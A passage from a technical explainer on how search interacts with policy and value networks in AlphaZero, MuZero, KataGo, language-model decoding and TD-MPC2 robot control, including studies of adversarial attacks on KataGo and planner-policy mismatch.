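After training, the researchers measured how often each agent made a necessary defensive move. Every test used a normal search of 32 simulations, so "off" in the table means that the tactical rules were off, not the search.

| Rules in training | Rules in the test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Soft | Off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
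| Forced | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| None | Forced | 100% | 99.4% |
| Forced | Forced | 100% | 99.6% |

Training with the forced rules improved the network's defence even after the rules were removed, by 12.6 percentage points in Gomoku and 33.2 in Go. Training with the soft rules helped about as much, even though they never removed a legal move.

Most of the defensive skill still came from having the rules present. Restoring them added 73.7 points in Gomoku and 65.8 in Go. If Li's team had compared only an agent that always had the rules with one that never did, they would have measured a gain of 86 points in Gomoku and 99 in Go, but they could not have told how much the network had learned.

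Training affected the policy head differently in the two games. In Go, the policy head's total probability for correct tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24%. In Gomoku it rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, yet the agent defended almost twice as often. Li and colleagues think that training in Gomoku changed the order of a few plausible moves, and that a small lead for one move was then enough for the search to choose differently.

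What agents learned from the forced rules also transferred poorly. On new examples of familiar Gomoku threats, one agent trained with the rules defended correctly 17.3% of the time, and its counterpart trained without them never did. On threats with unfamiliar shapes, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points. The forced rules handled 97% of the same positions when switched on.

The soft rules became less effective at test time as training went on. On the unfamiliar shapes, they started out as good as the forced rules but fell to between 55% and 61%. A fixed multiplier has less effect once the policy head gives another move a very high probability.

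These results come from very weak players. The Go agents learned from about 1,300 games each, compared with 29 million for the strongest AlphaGo Zero, and longer training might have taught them more. The scores near 100% result from the forced rules, which allow only moves that answer the threat, and not from anything the network learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two effects can be separated than of how large they usually are.

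A network can best replace search or rules in situations that its training covered well. Hamrick and colleagues mostly tested agents on tasks they had practised extensively in training, whereas necessary defences are rare in a beginner's games. This difference may explain why Li's agents seemed to depend on outside help far more than Hamrick's did.

### Random weights in the Tower of Hanoi

In *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL* (2025), Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues disabled MuZero's two outputs separately. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, some of which seem to lead away from the goal.

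The researchers trained MuZero normally, then reset either the value network or the policy network to random weights. This version of MuZero used separate networks, so resetting one left the other intact.

| Network reset | Problems near the goal | Problems far from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Little change | About ten times as many errors |
| Policy | Over ten times worse | Over ten times worse |

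Without a working value network, MuZero could probably still solve the easy problems because the search reached the goal and the reward head detected it. On long problems, the search stops well before the goal, so it has to rely on value estimates. Without a working policy network, the agent made more illegal or useless moves at every distance from the goal. In both cases, enough extra simulations compensated for the damage.

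Andrews and colleagues compare these failures with those of patients who have damage to the prefrontal cortex or the cerebellum. The results are preliminary and cover a single puzzle. Random weights are also a harsher test than leaving a part out, since they can push the search towards bad moves. A uniform prior, used in a test of MuZero's learned model described later, removes the policy head's influence without misdirecting the search.

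### Adding a value model back to a language model

The reverse experiment restores value estimates to an agent that normally acts without them. Developers often train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). PPO also trains a value model to predict the reward that a partly written text will eventually earn. After training, most developers keep the policy and discard the value model.

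Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept both the policy and the value model and ran an AlphaZero-style search before writing each token. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The search uses the same kind of selection rule as AlphaZero, with the language model as the prior, but considers only the most probable tokens at each step. It then picks the next token by visit count.

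One task was to continue a negative opening in a positive way. For the opening "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the policy alone selected "bad", which led to a negative sentence. The search looked a few tokens ahead and selected "person", and the text turned out positive.

PPO's values can be in the tens, so if untried tokens start at 0, the search may keep visiting only the first token with a good evaluation. The same problem delayed move B when unvisited moves started at a low value. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the method to start every untried token at the value of the text so far.

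In the sentiment task, search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive texts and 26 for negative ones, with similar fluency and variety. Human raters also preferred the results. In another task, search reduced toxicity in the generated text by 34%. The gain was smaller for general chatbots, whose win rate rose by 5 points.

In the sentiment task, Liu and colleagues also had the policy generate 50 complete continuations and used the value model to pick the best, which brought little or no improvement. The value model was therefore much more useful for guiding the text during generation than for choosing among finished texts. Training the policy for longer also improved results less than adding the search.

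### Value estimates in language-model agents

More recent methods apply the same idea to whole steps of reasoning or tool use instead of single tokens. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) groups them under reward-guided decoding and includes both simple step-by-step selection and full tree search. Some score how good a step is in itself, while others estimate the total future reward, as a value head does.

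In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025), one language model proposes several next steps, such as links to follow on a website. A second model gives each resulting state a value and a written reason for it, and a tree search uses the values to choose which state to explore next.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) builds on work from 2025 and 2026 that used a simpler method for mathematics and software engineering. The language model samples several possible next steps, and a critic picks the one with the highest value:

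π̂(s) = argmax_a Q^π(s, a)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking step a and then following the original policy π. A theorem guarantees that always choosing the step with the highest Q^π(s, a) does at least as well as π, provided the values are exact and the choice is among all possible steps. A real critic makes errors and scores only the steps that the language model proposes, so it may never score a good step to which the model assigns a low probability.

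The critic can be trained on a different agent from the one it guides. In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025), a critic trained only on the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose among steps proposed by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. This raised accuracy on a set of medical exam questions slightly, from 76.8% to 78.1%. Agents that worked in several steps generally gained the most, and simple prompting did not benefit.

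## When the value head is wrong, or both heads are

Value estimates improve an agent's choices only where they are accurate. Earlier sections covered cases where the policy head underrates a move but the value head rates it correctly. This section covers positions where the value head is wrong, whether or not the policy head is also wrong. It assumes an exact simulator to exclude errors from a learned model.

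| | Small budget | Large budget | Unlimited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head right, value head wrong | The prior decides most visits, so the agent usually plays the right move | The values outweigh the prior, so the agent may play the wrong move until the search reaches positions that correct them | Right move |
| Both heads wrong | Wrong move | Wrong move until the search finds what refutes it, possibly a reply with a low prior | Right move |

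When only the value head is wrong, an agent with a moderate budget can therefore play worse than its own raw network.

The last column assumes that the game is finite. With no limit on simulations, the search keeps returning to every move with a prior above zero, and eventually nearly every simulation reaches a finished game, where the rules give the exact result. The network's estimates then make up a vanishing share of each average. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises proven results about UCT, the older search without a prior. UCT finds the best action in the limit, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. In chess and Go, no real program can run enough simulations to get near that limit.

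### How search repairs value errors and how it spreads them

Search can correct a bad estimate in two ways. It can reach the end of the game and use the actual result, or it can average many estimates from further down the tree. If the errors of 100 evaluations are independent, the error of their average is typically a tenth as large as that of a single evaluation. But if the value head misvalues a feature that stays on the board throughout, all 100 evaluations are wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not help.

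The search also visits moves with high estimated values more often, including moves the value head has overestimated. Suppose ten moves are equally good and each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten evaluations will be about 0.31 too high on average, and the search will favour that move.

Averages are also slow to reflect a refutation. A move is bad if the opponent has one winning reply, even if the other nineteen are harmless, but the average includes the visits to all twenty. Minimax search, which Deep Blue used, gives each move the value it has after the opponent's best reply, so a single correct evaluation of the refutation is enough to reject the move. But a single wrong evaluation can also determine the result.

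In a small example tree, the player to move can choose A, with a prior of 0.6, or B, with a prior of 0.4. The value head correctly evaluates every position after A at +0.2. It rates the position after B at +0.8, but that position is lost because one of the opponent's twenty replies wins at once. After any of the other nineteen, +0.8 is correct. The replies have almost equal priors, but the winning reply has the lowest by a small margin, so the search tries it last. As in the earlier two-move example, c is 1.5 and untried moves start at 0.

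| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Search value of B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | A |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 0.80 | B |
| 27 | 6 | 21 | 0.71 | B |
| 50 | 22 | 28 | 0.29 | B |
| 59 | 30 | 29 | 0.24 | A |
| 800 | 757 | 43 | −0.16 | A |

B takes the lead at the fifth simulation because of the one overrated position. The search finds the winning reply at the 27th simulation, and every later visit to B follows that reply. Minimax would have lowered B's value to −1 immediately, but B's average still includes twenty evaluations of +0.8, so the agent needs another 32 simulations to change its move.

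If the policy head had given the winning reply the highest prior, the search would have tried it on B's second visit, and B would never have led. A good prior for the opponent's replies can therefore limit the damage from a bad value estimate.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

In the 1980s, researchers invented games in which deeper minimax searches chose worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether it can also occur in Monte Carlo tree search.

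In these artificial games, every position is either won or lost for the player to move. In a won position, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. No move is a mistake when γ = 0, and only one move in each won position keeps the win when γ = 1.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that with γ = 1 and enough exploration, UCT gets worse with more search even if every evaluation is perfect. Suppose each position has two moves. Right after the first move, the first player is winning in 100% of positions if that move was correct and 0% if it was wrong. One move later the figures are 100% and 50%, because the opponent can answer the wrong move with a mistake. Six moves from the root they are 69% and 66%. The difference halves with every level, so a search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results gives the two moves nearly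 the same value. Minimax would choose correctly with the same evaluations, so the failure comes from averaging.

The theorem requires an exploration constant of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for N simulations, which is about 330 for 100 simulations and far above normal settings. In the experiments, the effect appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, up to 50 moves deep, and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. They drew the evaluations from the scores Stockfish gives, without searching, to won and lost chess positions.

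With γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions at every exploration setting and number of moves per position tested. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. With γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Chess has many unforgiving positions. Using deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of the positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. But the critical rate varies between chess positions, while their games keep it constant. Their search also had no policy prior, and AlphaZero's prior counteracts the even spread of visits that causes the problem. The results show that averaging can make a longer search worse, but not that this happens to AlphaZero in chess. Search did harm the Minipacman agents that scored lower with 3,125 simulations and an exact simulator, though possibly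 for a different reason.

### Plaskett's puzzle in 2021

Search can also fail because the evidence it needs is too many moves ahead. A well-known example is Plaskett's puzzle, a chess problem that the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created in 1970. The English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to several leading players at a tournament in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. In the corrected version, White forces mate in 15 moves, starting with a knight check on f6. Two moves later White gives up the knight, although Black is already ahead in material.

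In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave this position to Leela Chess Zero, which had not found the mate after examining 60 million positions.

| Move | Prior | Share of search | Evaluation in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (wins) | 7.4% | 7.4% | −5.60 |
| Knight takes on e3 | 15.8% | 92.5% | not reported |
| Pawn promotes to a rook | not reported | under 0.1% | −4.67 |

Leela estimated White's chance of winning after the correct move at 4.9%. Maharaj and colleagues name the rook promotion as Leela's preferred move, which is odd, since nearly all the search went to the capture on e3.

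The policy head ranked the winning move too low, but its prior of 7.4% was not negligible, and the move received about 4.4 million visits. When the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million. The original search therefore came fairly close to the number it needed, though the two runs are only roughly comparable because a search behaves differently when it starts one move later. The bigger problem was that the value head rated almost every position before the mate as lost for White, so nothing directed the search deep enough to find the whole combination.

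Stockfish solved the puzzle after about 24 minutes and 1.9 billion positions. The researchers estimated that Leela had the equivalent of 34 times as much computing power. But once it had the first move, Stockfish needed around 500 million positions to find the mate, roughly 90 times as many as Leela.

These figures are for a network from 2021. Newer Leela networks such as Chessformer are much stronger, so the figures don't measure Leela's current strength. They are still useful as an example of how a search can miss a forced win.

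### KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program created by David Wu, trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. It has a weakness that opponents can exploit in game after game, not just in a single composed puzzle.

In Go, players capture a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could query while searching. The attacker learned to build a small group and let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late, and lost so many stones that the game was decided.

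The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. People can copy the method, and a Go expert on Wang's team used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server.

For most of a typical game, KataGo put its own chance of winning above 99%. This often changed only one move before the capture.

Wu suggested an explanation in comments on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. It may have learned to count a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. That works for a branching chain, but in a ring the count can travel round and include the same liberties again. Large rings that matter probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training put little pressure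 on the network to learn a better method.

### Agreement between the heads is not a check

Both heads can share this kind of blind spot. Wu manually checked the policy and value outputs of networks from three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on ring positions. He found that all three misjudged the positions badly, as KataGo did.

An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo lost 247 of 250 games this way. After KataGo's last move, its value head always gave it a winning chance above 99.5%. The network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

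Passing would be a reasonable choice for a player 134 points ahead, so the policy head's move was consistent with the value head's estimate, but both were wrong. The attacker's value head, which had trained on such games, predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of the time, close to the true 98.8%. A network can therefore learn to judge these positions, but KataGo's training had not covered them.

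Because the policy and value heads share layers and training games, neither provides an independent check on the other. In familiar positions, both are usually right because training covered similar ones, so when they agree, the move is usually good. But they can agree just as firmly where training covered nothing similar, so agreement by itself is no evidence that either head is right. The three other programs had the same problem, so even agreement between separately trained networks may only reflect a shared gap in their training.

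### More search against the attacks

Search helped KataGo against the ring attack, but not nearly enough. The table also includes later networks with the defences described below, each facing an attacker trained or adapted to beat it.

| KataGo-style network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | No search | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
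| 2022, no defence | Ring | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on ring positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
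| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The results for one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each.

Wang's team tested whether more search improves KataGo's judgement. They took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits.

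A ring can be doomed many moves before its capture, and until the search reaches the capture, the value head scores every position along the way as if the ring were safe. Attackers can exploit this. Attackers trained against a KataGo that searched more made the capture an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 for an attacker trained against less search.

The "gift" attack exploits a mistake that plays out over far fewer moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes an attacker that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo seems to expect to take a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that research, Wu calls this a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and value heads. The raw network's predictions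 did not change when he switched to another version of the repetition rule. Because the mistake shows up so soon, search corrects it more easily than the mistake about the ring, and the attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers changed its training first. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported dramatic changes in both policy and value predictions within two months. By May 2023, a new network using 32 visits per move won all 50 of its games against the original attacker.

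Wang and colleagues restored the attack by training their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that network with 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports the 65% and 27% for the December 2023 network. A different attacker then beat the May 2024 network, so its higher win rate does not mean that KataGo had become weaker.

A forum post by Wu (lightvector) in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* helps explain why progress was slow. The new networks had improved mostly in positions close to the capture, and this knowledge had to spread to earlier positions through further rounds of training. For example, once the value head correctly evaluates a ring as lost three moves before its capture, a search starting several moves earlier can reach that evaluation, and the next network can be trained on the result.

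Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic version, with nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved defender. When it could search, the final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time. The ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the defender, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Search was a good defence against another new attacker, which won 81% of games when the defender had 512 visits but only 4% when it had 4,096.

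They also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points on the board directly. The transformer still lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker, which should not have happened if Wu's explanation depended entirely on convolution. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

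None of the defences stopped newly trained attackers, although most made the attacks harder or more expensive.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

An April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page still describes neural networks for Go as weak in positions with very large groups or races to capture. Rings are an extreme example of both.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so we can learn little about the ring attack from the result.

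KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, promises in its announcement *Transformers are here* that analysis will be stronger, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", for the same amount of search. The improvement may extend to some ring positions, but the claim is about ordinary analysis, not about opponents trained to find mistakes. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was also strong in normal games, but it still lost to the ring attack.

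## Planning with a learned model in MuZero

KataGo uses the rules of Go to compute every position in its search tree, so the stones are in the right place even when its network badly misjudges a ring of them. MuZero's search has no such guarantee, because below the root it relies entirely on the network's predictions without checking them against the real environment.

Even with unlimited simulations, MuZero's search would find only the best plan according to the learned model, which may be a poor plan in the real game. The model's errors do not build up from one real move to the next, because MuZero encodes the new observation after each move and starts a new search from it.

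### How errors enter the search value

Recall that a MuZero simulation backs up its predicted rewards plus the value head's estimate of the last state, with later terms discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

If γ is 0.9 and a three-step simulation has predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and a final value of 5, then G = 0.9 + 0.729 × 5 ≈ 4.55. The table shows how G changes if a prediction is too high by 1.

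| Prediction that is 1 too high | Effect on this backup | Effect on Q after ten simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the root action | +1 | +1 |
| Reward for the next action, which four of the ten simulations take | +0.9 | +0.36 |
| Value of this simulation's last state | +0.73 | +0.07 |
| Value of every state, one to three steps down | +0.73 | +0.73 to +0.9 |

All ten backups include the full error in the reward for the root action, so averaging does not reduce it. A single wrong value has little effect on the average, but a value head that overestimates every state raises Q by nearly the full error.

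In Atari, MuZero's discount factor of 0.997 hardly reduces errors from the value head. With 50 simulations the search tree is at most 50 steps deep, and 0.997⁵⁰ is about 0.86, so the value head's estimate keeps at least 86% of its weight in every backup.

Errors in the hidden state are harder to express in a formula. The dynamics function and all three heads take the hidden state as input, so one inaccurate transition can distort every reward, value and prior below it in the search tree.

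### Value equivalence

A model only needs to predict the quantities that planning uses, an idea called *value equivalence*. For example, a self-driving car does not need to model how the clouds in its video feed will move (Voelcker, Ahmadian et al., 2023, *λ-AC*).

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact definition of value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. The definition uses a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. For a policy π and a function v, the k-step Bellman update of a state is the expected discounted reward over the next k steps under π, plus the expected value of γᵏ times v at the state reached. A model is value equivalent of order k if its k-step updates match those of the real environment for every policy and every function in the two sets. As k grows, the contribution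 of v shrinks to zero, and the condition becomes that every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the real environment.

A model that gives the right value for every deterministic policy is good enough for optimal planning. But even a game with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies, and MuZero learns only from the ones it has followed. If no past version of the agent ever opened a door, a model can be value equivalent for all those versions' policies and still be completely wrong about what is behind the door.

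### How accurate MuZero's model is

He et al. tested how far MuZero achieves value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. To measure the model's error, they fed it a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the sum with the discounted sum of rewards the real environment gave for the same actions. This comparison doesn't use the value head, so any error comes from the learned model, including its reward head.

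The first test used the agent's own behaviour, which should be the easiest case because it produced the training data. The model's errors were close to zero over one or a few steps, but grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps the model was unrolled for in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

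The researchers then evaluated every possible eight-step action sequence in Cart Pole and every four-step sequence in the other two games. Cart Pole has two actions, so there were 256 sequences per state. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This pattern seemed clearer later in training, possibly because the agent's behaviour had become less varied.

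They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model predicts the wrong rewards for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

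### Planning with and without the prior

To find out how these errors affect decisions, He and colleagues ran the search with either the learned model or an exact one, and with either the policy head's prior or a uniform prior. They also replaced the value head with random playouts inside the model, so that a good value head could not compensate for the model's errors.

| Game | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, learned prior |
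|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the exact model | Beats the policy head alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy head alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but never beats the policy head alone |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with the learned model improved on the policy head much less than planning with the exact model did, even with the learned prior.

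The researchers conclude that MuZero's prior both speeds up the search and keeps it in areas where the model is accurate. Except in Breakout, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one reduced performance more with the learned model than with the exact one, and this larger loss did not shrink quickly as the number of simulations grew. If the prior only made the search faster, the loss should have been similar with both models, and extra simulations should have made up for it. In Cart Pole, the researchers also measured the model's errors along the paths that the search explored. With the learned prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour and the errors were smaller.

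The test is hard on the learned model because random playouts consist mostly of actions that a trained agent would avoid, and in Lunar Lander the search planned 128 steps ahead with a model trained to predict only ten. With its value head and normal search, MuZero clearly outperformed its policy head in all three games. It also matched AlphaZero in Go, so an agent with a learned model can be strong. The small gain Hamrick and colleagues got from an exact simulator is consistent with this, since their search kept its learned prior.

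Overruling the prior is therefore riskier in MuZero than in AlphaZero. In the earlier two-move example, move B had a prior of 0.01 and a value of 0.7. AlphaZero's simulator computes the position after B exactly, so only the value head's estimate of it can be wrong. If MuZero has almost never played B, its dynamics function has been trained on hardly any examples of what follows, and the reward and value heads make their predictions from a hidden state that may be wrong. A high search value for B may mean that B is a neglected good move or that the model is wrong about it, and the search cannot distinguish between the two.

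During training, trying such a move is useful in both cases, because the real result goes into the training data. In a match or a deployed system, a mistake hurts the agent's performance without that benefit. Root noise, flatter priors and heavier weights on the values all make the search explore unusual actions sooner, so they also expose it to more model errors.

### Games with an element of chance

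The three environments in that study had no randomness. In stochastic environments, the loss that trains MuZero's model and value head together can have a further problem.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A perfect model of this action predicts one of the two states at random, each half the time. The loss compares the value of the predicted state with the outcome of the real game. The prediction and the real outcome are independent, so they differ in half of the training examples. With the correct values of 10 and 0, the average squared error is 50. If the value head rates both states at 5, the error is 25, so training favours the wrong values.

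In 2023, Voelcker and colleagues proved that minimising MuZero's loss can miss the true model and values even when the network can represent both. They described this as a bias in random environments generally. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, narrowed the claim to models that are themselves random. The original MuZero has a deterministic dynamics function, which predicts a single hidden state for each action. The value head can correctly rate that state at the average value of the possible outcomes, so the bias does not arise. It does affect variants with random models, such as one Antonoglou and colleagues published in 2022.

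The 2025 paper also offers a correction for stochastic models. The training program draws several predictions from the model, estimates how much their values vary, and subtracts that variance from the loss. It trains the value head separately, on real states. Stochastic models may be worth this extra effort, since they improved performance in some environments. A search also cannot plan a different response to each outcome if one hidden state represents both.

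### The same design in robot control

Robots need continuous actions, such as the force to apply at each joint, so a search cannot list every action and count visits. The best-known method similar to MuZero for such tasks is TD-MPC2 (Hansen et al., 2023). *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) places TD-MPC2 in the MuZero-style, value-equivalent family because TD-MPC2 trains its reward and value networks on predicted hidden states.

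TD-MPC2's planner samples many short action sequences, some from the policy network and the rest from a broad random distribution. It scores each sequence by three predicted rewards plus a discounted value estimate, which is the formula for G with n = 3. It then samples again around the best sequences, repeats this several times, carries out the first action of the final plan and plans again. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that this takes 9,216 model evaluations per decision.

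The planner chooses every action, but the value network learns from a different policy. Its training target for an action is

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the real reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy network would take there. The planner often takes another action in s′. This is *planner-policy mismatch*, and it leaves the value network estimating actions that rarely appear in its data.

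Suppose that in s′ the policy network would choose an action that is really worth 6, but the value network estimates its value at 14. The planner takes a different action, so no real result corrects the estimate. With a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the previous action becomes 13.9 instead of 5.9, so the error spreads one step back. Training also pushes the policy network towards actions with high estimated values, and so towards overestimated ones. The planner then adds these estimates to the ends of its plans and picks the highest-scoring plans.

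MuZero largely avoids this problem because its policy targets and, in Atari, the later part of its value targets come from searches. Doing the same in continuous control would take a great deal of computation. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that every example in a training batch would need its own search, and a batch typically contains 256 examples.

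### How large the overestimates are

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns that its policy network actually earned.

| Task | Action dimensions | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

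An overestimate of 2,159% is more than 20 times the true return. Errors this large do not always ruin the agent's decisions, because the ranking of the plans stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same amount.

Planning can keep an agent from visiting states that its value function overrates, which leaves the overestimates uncorrected. Lin and colleagues show this with a small example. From one starting point, the planner always reaches an end state worth 10, so it never visits another end state that the value function overrates. From a different starting point, it heads for the overrated state. An agent that followed its value estimates directly would have visited that state early in training and corrected the error.

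Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the mismatch matters more here than errors in the model. They compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but never plans with it. The two models were about equally accurate. Adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q made MR.Q worse in 16 of 17 tasks, while the planner helped TD-MPC2 in 12 of the 17. With the planner, MR.Q overestimated values in nearly every task, and the overestimation was lowest in the one task where planning helped.

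This is compatible with the study of MuZero's model, where errors grew with the length of the prediction. TD-MPC2 predicts only three steps ahead, which limits the model's errors and makes the plan depend more on the value estimate at the end. Longer plans would also be harder to find by random search. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding one that advances three steps, but only about one chance in ten million of finding one that advances ten, even with a perfect model and perfect values.

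### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

One group of remedies changes the policy network so that the value network has to estimate fewer unfamiliar actions. Lin and colleagues' method, TD-M(PC)², trains the policy network to maximise

Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

The α term keeps the policy varied. The β term penalizes the policy for choosing actions that were unlikely under μ, the action distribution the planner used when it collected the data. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimates and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid tasks, but helped only slightly on seven easier dog and humanoid tasks. In two tasks, a version that simply copied the planner did almost as well, which suggests that staying close to the data matters more than the exact strength of the constraint.

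*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces BMPC, which relies mainly on training its policy network to copy its planner, much as AlphaZero trains its policy head on search results. To save computation, it stores old plans and refreshes only a few at a time. On seven difficult tasks, it needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach 90% of its final score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. Its policy network became nearly as good as its planner, so the agent could act without planning with little loss in performance.

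Training the value network with the better policy improved performance, but using that policy only to suggest plans did not. This supports the view that the mismatch harms performance through the value estimates.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) treats TD-MPC2 and BMPC as two extremes of one method. The policy network learns to maximise its estimated value minus λ times its divergence from the planner. Setting λ to zero gives TD-MPC2, and a very large λ gives BMPC. Agents trained with intermediate values of λ performed better than either extreme and learned some tasks on which both failed. Because the stored plans come from many past versions of the planner, the method can also train a separate network to summarise them and measure the policy's divergence from that network instead.

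### Making the values more cautious

Chang and colleagues kept the policy network's objective but changed how the agent estimates values. Their agent, MRS.Q, adds planning to MR.Q and trains ten value functions. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates, both in the training target and at the end of each plan. The estimates should be similar for familiar actions, so taking the minimum changes little there, but they vary more for unfamiliar actions, where it removes many of the overestimates.

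The table compares the methods after a million training steps. A Gym score of 1 equals the performance of TD3, a standard agent that does not plan. The other scores are average returns divided by 1,000.

| Method | Change | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
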